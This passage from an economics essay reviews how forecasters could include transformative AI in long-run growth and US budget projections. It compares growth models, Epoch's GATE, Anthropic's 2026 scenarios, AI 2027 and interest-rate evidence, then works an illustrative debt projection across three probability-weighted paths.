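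This difference explains why climate scientists have narrowed their range of estimates while forecasts of AI's effect on growth remain far apart. It also means that a panel on AI could not simply copy the IPCC's methods. With no accepted theory to constrain them, its members might only average their opinions and make the result seem more authoritative than it is.

But good physics covers only part of a climate forecast. Future emissions depend on politics and the price of technology, and energy forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for years. Modellers therefore run several scenarios without saying which is most likely. Physics also offers little help in estimating damage, which depends on how societies respond to conditions they have never faced. Economists still chose a value for α, published it and revised it as critics objected.

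Forecasts for AI should have wider ranges than those for climate change, because both the technology and the response to it are poorly understood. Nuclear strategists understood the physics very well but still had to guess what frightened leaders would do. In 2020, epidemiologists could describe how a virus spreads, but most economic models did not include lockdowns.

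## Ways of putting transformative AI into a forecast

Forecasters can include transformative AI by using growth models, sets of scenarios or market prices. Each method depends on an assumption that past data cannot settle, and each fails in a different way.

### When output pays for research

Growth accounting takes productivity growth as given. Trammell and Korinek review models that explain it with a feedback loop, in which output pays for machines, machines do research, and research raises output. With a constant population, the loop needs two equations:

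Y ∝ A·K^α

g_A ∝ K^ξ / A^β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the letters A, K and α stand for productivity, capital and capital's share of income, as in growth accounting. The number ξ measures how much research speeds up when more machines work on it. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If people invest a constant share of output, capital grows in step with output, and the two equations combine into

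g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, each gain in productivity makes the next one come faster. So growth accelerates when

ξ/(1−α) > β

Estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that β is about three times ξ if AI does all research. With ξ at 1, β at 3 and capital's share at one third, the exponent is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so each doubling of productivity cuts its growth rate by about 65 percent and the boom fades. If machines also take over most production and capital's share rises to 80 percent, the exponent is 5 − 3 = 2, and each doubling of productivity quadruples its growth rate.

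The result depends heavily on the ratio of ξ to β, and estimates of it differ:

| Evidence used | ξ/β if AI does all research | Capital share above which growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Research in the whole economy | About 1/3 | 67 percent |
| The same, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | About 3/5 | 40 percent |
| Software for AI | Above 1 | Any share |
| Computer chips | About 5 | Any share |

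Capital already receives about 40 percent of income in the US private business sector, so under the second row's assumptions, acceleration would be possible as soon as AI could do all research. The figures for software and chips may be too high, because they attribute all of each industry's progress to that industry, even though some of it came from inventions elsewhere.

Trammell and Korinek describe several things that could stop the loop. Some experiments have to run one after another, however many researchers there are. Firms may not pay for an invention if a better one will soon replace it. Research may also need information that only ordinary economic activity produces. Growth that kept accelerating in this way would become infinite on a finite date, so the equations must fail before then.

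The model gives a forecaster a condition to check but no date, though Trammell and Korinek offer one hint about timing. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, but nobody knows when software will be that efficient.

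### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model work as tasks of varying complexity, with AI gradually learning to do more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse.

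Korinek and Suh's scenarios include full automation within 20 years and within five. In Cunningham's comparison of forecasts, the 20-year scenario adds 18 percentage points to annual growth. When Korinek and Suh fit their model to economic data, wages first rise and then fall.

Wages can fall before AI can do everything, if automation advances faster than investment in machines. Suppose an economy has enough machines to do the work of nine people for every worker. While AI can do less than 90 percent of tasks, machines do those tasks, and people are scarce and well paid in the rest. Once AI can do more than 90 percent, there are too many people for the remaining tasks, and some have to compete with machines. Their pay depends on what the machines cost. If the economy had eleven times as many machines, the threshold would be 99 percent.

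To use this model, a forecaster must assume how fast AI moves up the scale of complexity and whether the scale has a maximum. The model's forecast of how far wages would fall is less robust than its forecast that growth would accelerate. Trammell and Korinek show that a slightly different production function also fits the same data but implies a different wage level after full automation.

### GATE

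The research group Epoch AI built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), patterned after climate models such as DICE. It links computing power to the tasks AI can do, those tasks to output, and output back to investment in more computing power. Users can change the assumptions on a website.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, annual growth of world output can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent once AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to slow growth much more. They then made three changes that should slow it: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose tasks to AI cannot move to others. Growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

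These results differ greatly from those of Jones and Tonetti, who found that unlimited automation of a third of the economy would raise output by only about 19 percent in total. Part of the difference comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.3 in their calculation and about 0.6 in GATE. At 0.6, their formula gives a total gain of roughly 70 percent from automating 30 percent of the economy, equivalent to three years of growth at 20 percent. So very high growth partway through automation may not last unless AI keeps taking over new tasks at the same pace.

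GATE has already failed one test. It calculated that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, but the largest project announced at the time was worth $500 billion, spread over several years. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that the model may leave out something investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight, because investors in the model spend 15 percent of world output even when they are cautious. GATE's default settings also produced growth of 23 percent for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely to be correct.

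The model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology through firms, which makes its growth forecasts too high. It also leaves out growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and the possibility that AI software rapidly improves itself, which could make them too low. A forecaster can reasonably use the model to find out which assumptions matter most, but should not copy its dates.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

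Forecasters can use a set of scenarios instead of choosing a single path. In September 2026, the research institute of the AI company Anthropic published three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from estimates of how much firms used AI in mid-2026 and then assumes different rates of progress.

The main calculation is short. In the modest scenario, AI can help with 20 percent of all work by 2030, people use it for 20 percent of that, and it raises productivity there by 35 percent, or 0.30 in logarithms. Labour receives 60 percent of income. The gain in TFP is then

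0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072

That is 0.7 percent, almost the same as Acemoglu's first estimate for a whole decade. GDP rises by more than this because firms respond by investing. The other two scenarios put larger numbers into the same model:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
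| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

In the extreme scenario, wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher. Total labour income hardly changes, so nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would compensate office and professional workers for their losses. That is roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

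Some of these results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, if the economy could add capital only slowly, the gain in GDP would be 21 percent and the average wage would fall by 9 percent. If it could add capital without limit at the usual cost, the gain in GDP would be 43 percent and the average wage would rise by 30 percent.

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their three scenarios and write that none can yet be ruled out. They stop at 2030, largely because the model has no robots. AI also does little to speed up research in the model, so Trammell and Korinek's loop has little effect. A long-run forecaster would have to assume a growth rate for the years after 2030. In the extreme scenario, output would rise by about half over the following 20 years if growth went back to 2 percent, but sixteenfold if growth stayed at 15 percent.

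Anthropic sells AI systems and gains if customers and investors expect them to have large effects. One of the paper's starting values also comes from Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude. The paper has some protection against bias, because anyone can change the inputs in a public version of the paper's model, and because one co-author, Charles Jones, expects AI's large gains to take decades. Anthropic's financial interest matters much more for the choice of scenarios than for the arithmetic that follows.

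### Scenarios from public institutions

Public institutions have been more cautious. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has published nothing beyond its small adjustment to the baseline.

In June 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of American income per person under several possible futures. In the main one, AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. In another, AI surpasses human intelligence and income shoots upwards. In the last, humanity dies out and income falls to zero. The economists wrote that they had little evidence for giving the two extreme cases much weight.

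The chart shows that a central bank can publish such cases without changing its forecast. But the extreme lines were not based on a model of taxes, wages or interest rates, so a finance ministry could not have used them for planning.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025, tells a single detailed story. AI companies first automate programming and then AI research, progress speeds up, and by the end of 2027 AI is far more capable than people. In one of the story's two endings, the companies race ahead and lose control, and in the other they slow down.

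Separate forecasts of computing power and research speed support the dates. The story is mostly about companies and governments, and it has no yearly figures for wages or tax revenue that a budget office could use.

Detail makes a story more useful for planning but less likely to come true exactly. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Officials can still use the story to consider what they would do at each step.

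The authors have changed their dates twice. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, returned to the earlier date in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

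Revisions this large would make the story a poor basis for next year's budget, but they matter less for a forecast of 2050. If growth of 15 percent begins three years earlier, output in 2050 is 43 percent higher. If growth is 15 percent instead of 5 percent for 20 years, output is six times as high. The growth rate therefore matters more to a long-run forecast than the exact year when faster growth begins.

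### Interest rates as a forecast

In a January 2023 essay and a later paper, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if investors expected transformative AI. They proposed using these rates instead of building a forecast.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason too. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. Economists write the first effect as

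r = δ + η·g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and δ is the return people would want even if their incomes never grew. η measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If δ is 1 percent, η is 1, and growth is certain, then 2 percent growth gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and 20 percent growth gives 21 percent.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that higher real interest rates tended to go with higher growth across countries. At the start of 2023, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5 percent. From this rate, the researchers concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic, within the next 30 years.

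The conclusion is convincing if the question is whether investors were nearly certain of it. Interest rates are much less informative about a small chance. Suppose there is a 14 percent chance that growth will be 20 percent for 25 years, and that it will otherwise be 2 percent. With the same values of δ and η, the 25-year interest rate rises only from 3.0 to 3.6 percent. It would hardly rise further even if growth in the unlikely case were infinite, because the largest possible effect is

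−ln(1 − 0.14) / 25 = 0.6 percentage points

A bond payment is worth almost nothing to someone who is already immensely rich, so exactly how rich they are makes little difference to the interest rate. A 14 percent chance of extinction would have the same effect on the rate as that wealth, so economists cannot tell from the rate whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

Other factors can easily move interest rates by 0.6 percentage points. By 2025 the 30-year real rate had risen to about 2.5 percent. In the formula, a 26 percent chance of transformative AI would explain that rise, but larger government deficits could also explain it.

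Critics also doubt that bond prices reflect careful thought about AI. An investor who expects transformative AI could bet against long-term bonds, but might wait many years for the profit and could not enjoy it after a catastrophe. People who fear losing their jobs may save more, which would lower interest rates. And if most gains go to a few owners of capital, average growth is a poor guide to what most savers expect for themselves.

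Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. That would be a strange response to better AI, which suggests that the theory leaves out something important or that other news moved yields.

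Corporate spending is a different kind of evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure by 2025. That is far more than in any earlier AI boom, but a company may also invest because it fears what would happen if a competitor built transformative AI first. The same companies publish many of the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions.

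A budget office could check its baseline against long-term real interest rates. Very high rates would be a good reason to revisit a baseline that leaves out transformative AI, but ordinary rates do not justify giving transformative AI zero probability.

### Weaknesses the methods share

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the research institute RAND and found problems that affect nearly all of them. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it.

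No AGI forecast has yet reached its predicted date, so nobody has a track record on the main question. In an older study of 95 predictions, those by experts were indistinguishable from those by other people. Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to AGI either, since superforecasters and specialists still disagreed about the dangers of AI after months of structured debate.

Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology, but 69 years is a very long delay for machines that are better at everything. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the wording of the questions. A budget office that took its date from such a survey would have to choose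 between these definitions.

Small changes in the inputs can shift a model's forecast by decades, and independent researchers have rarely tried to reproduce the best-known models. Few people build these models. Anton Korinek, for example, is an author of the growth review, the task model and Anthropic's scenarios, so agreement among the three would be weaker evidence than it appears.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals. They give their lowest rating to specific dates and to forecasts of AI's economic impact. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, so a signal can be robust without being much help in predicting growth in 2050.

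One proposal is to treat forecasts of transformative AI the way defence planners treat possible wars, as cases to prepare for even when their probability is disputed. That is sensible for emergency planning, but a finance ministry that has to compare AI with an ageing population or a banking crisis still needs at least a rough probability.

### A baseline with two conditional paths

A budget office could add transformative AI to its publications without changing its baseline. The outline below covers the United States from 2026 to 2056 and uses round numbers, several of them invented.

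The office would first describe two alternatives to the baseline in terms that statisticians can check later. On the faster-growth path, AI does a large share of today's office work from the mid-2030s, but people are still needed for much of the economy. On the transformative path, AI and robots can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people, and firms use them widely.

The office would then ask an outside panel of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters for probabilities, and publish the spread of their answers as well as the median. It would help to divide the question into the stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. Suppose the panel sees a 25 percent chance that the technology exists by the mid-2030s, a 40 percent chance that firms then adopt it quickly, and a 50 percent chance that growth then reaches 10 percent. The probability of the transformative path is

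0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5 percent

The office would forecast baseline growth with its usual method. For the faster path, it could use the 3.5 percent growth that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected from rapid AI progress. For the transformative path, it would need a growth model, and in this example it assumes 10 percent growth.

Debt follows from a standard formula:

new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + primary deficit

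Suppose debt starts at 100 percent of GDP, the primary deficit (spending minus revenue, excluding interest payments) is 2.5 percent of GDP, and the real interest rate equals the growth rate of 1.8 percent. The debt ratio then rises by 2.5 points a year and reaches 175 percent in 2056, which happens to match CBO's projection. All three paths are identical until 2036. On the faster path, the interest rate then rises to 3 percent, and the primary deficit falls to 1.5 percent because some spending grows more slowly than the economy.

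| | Baseline | Faster growth | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80 percent | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Annual growth after 2036 | 1.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 10 percent |
| Output in 2056 | 1.7 times today's | 2.4 times | 8.0 times |
| Debt in 2056 | 175 percent of GDP | 142 percent | 83 to 325 percent |

The probability-weighted average of output is 2.1 times today's level, while the median stays at the baseline's 1.7.

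The range for debt on the transformative path is wide because it depends on two further assumptions, about interest rates and revenue. Real interest rates might rise to 5 percent or to 10 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent although growth exceeds 15 percent, but Korinek and colleagues admit that their model lacks the link between growth and interest rates that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on. Revenue is just as uncertain. The primary deficit might rise from 2.5 to 10 percent of GDP if labour's share of income collapsed while tax rates stayed the same and spending kept pace with the economy.

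| Debt in 2056 on the transformative path | Revenue keeps pace with GDP | Revenue falls by 7.5 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate of 5 percent | 83 percent of GDP | 183 percent |
| Real interest rate of 10 percent | 175 percent | 325 percent |

So even growth of 10 percent a year would not guarantee lower debt. Congress could learn from this table that how it taxes capital might matter more to the budget than the boom, even if its members disagree about when AGI will arrive.

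Population figures and current law would come from the same sources as now, and the baseline growth rate from past data. The faster path comes from a survey of economists who have never seen such an economy, though other economists could repeat the survey. The probabilities, the transformative growth rate, the response of interest rates and the behaviour of Congress would all be judgements. The office could publish a list of these judgements and let readers replace them with their own, as Epoch AI and Anthropic already do online.

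To stop politicians from picking whichever path suited them, the office would use only the baseline when it estimates the cost of a law.

The office should also say in advance what would make it revise the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and for when AI does more than half of AI research. The office could also ask its panel to forecast such milestones two or three years ahead. Within a few budget cycles, it would have some evidence about whose probabilities to trust.
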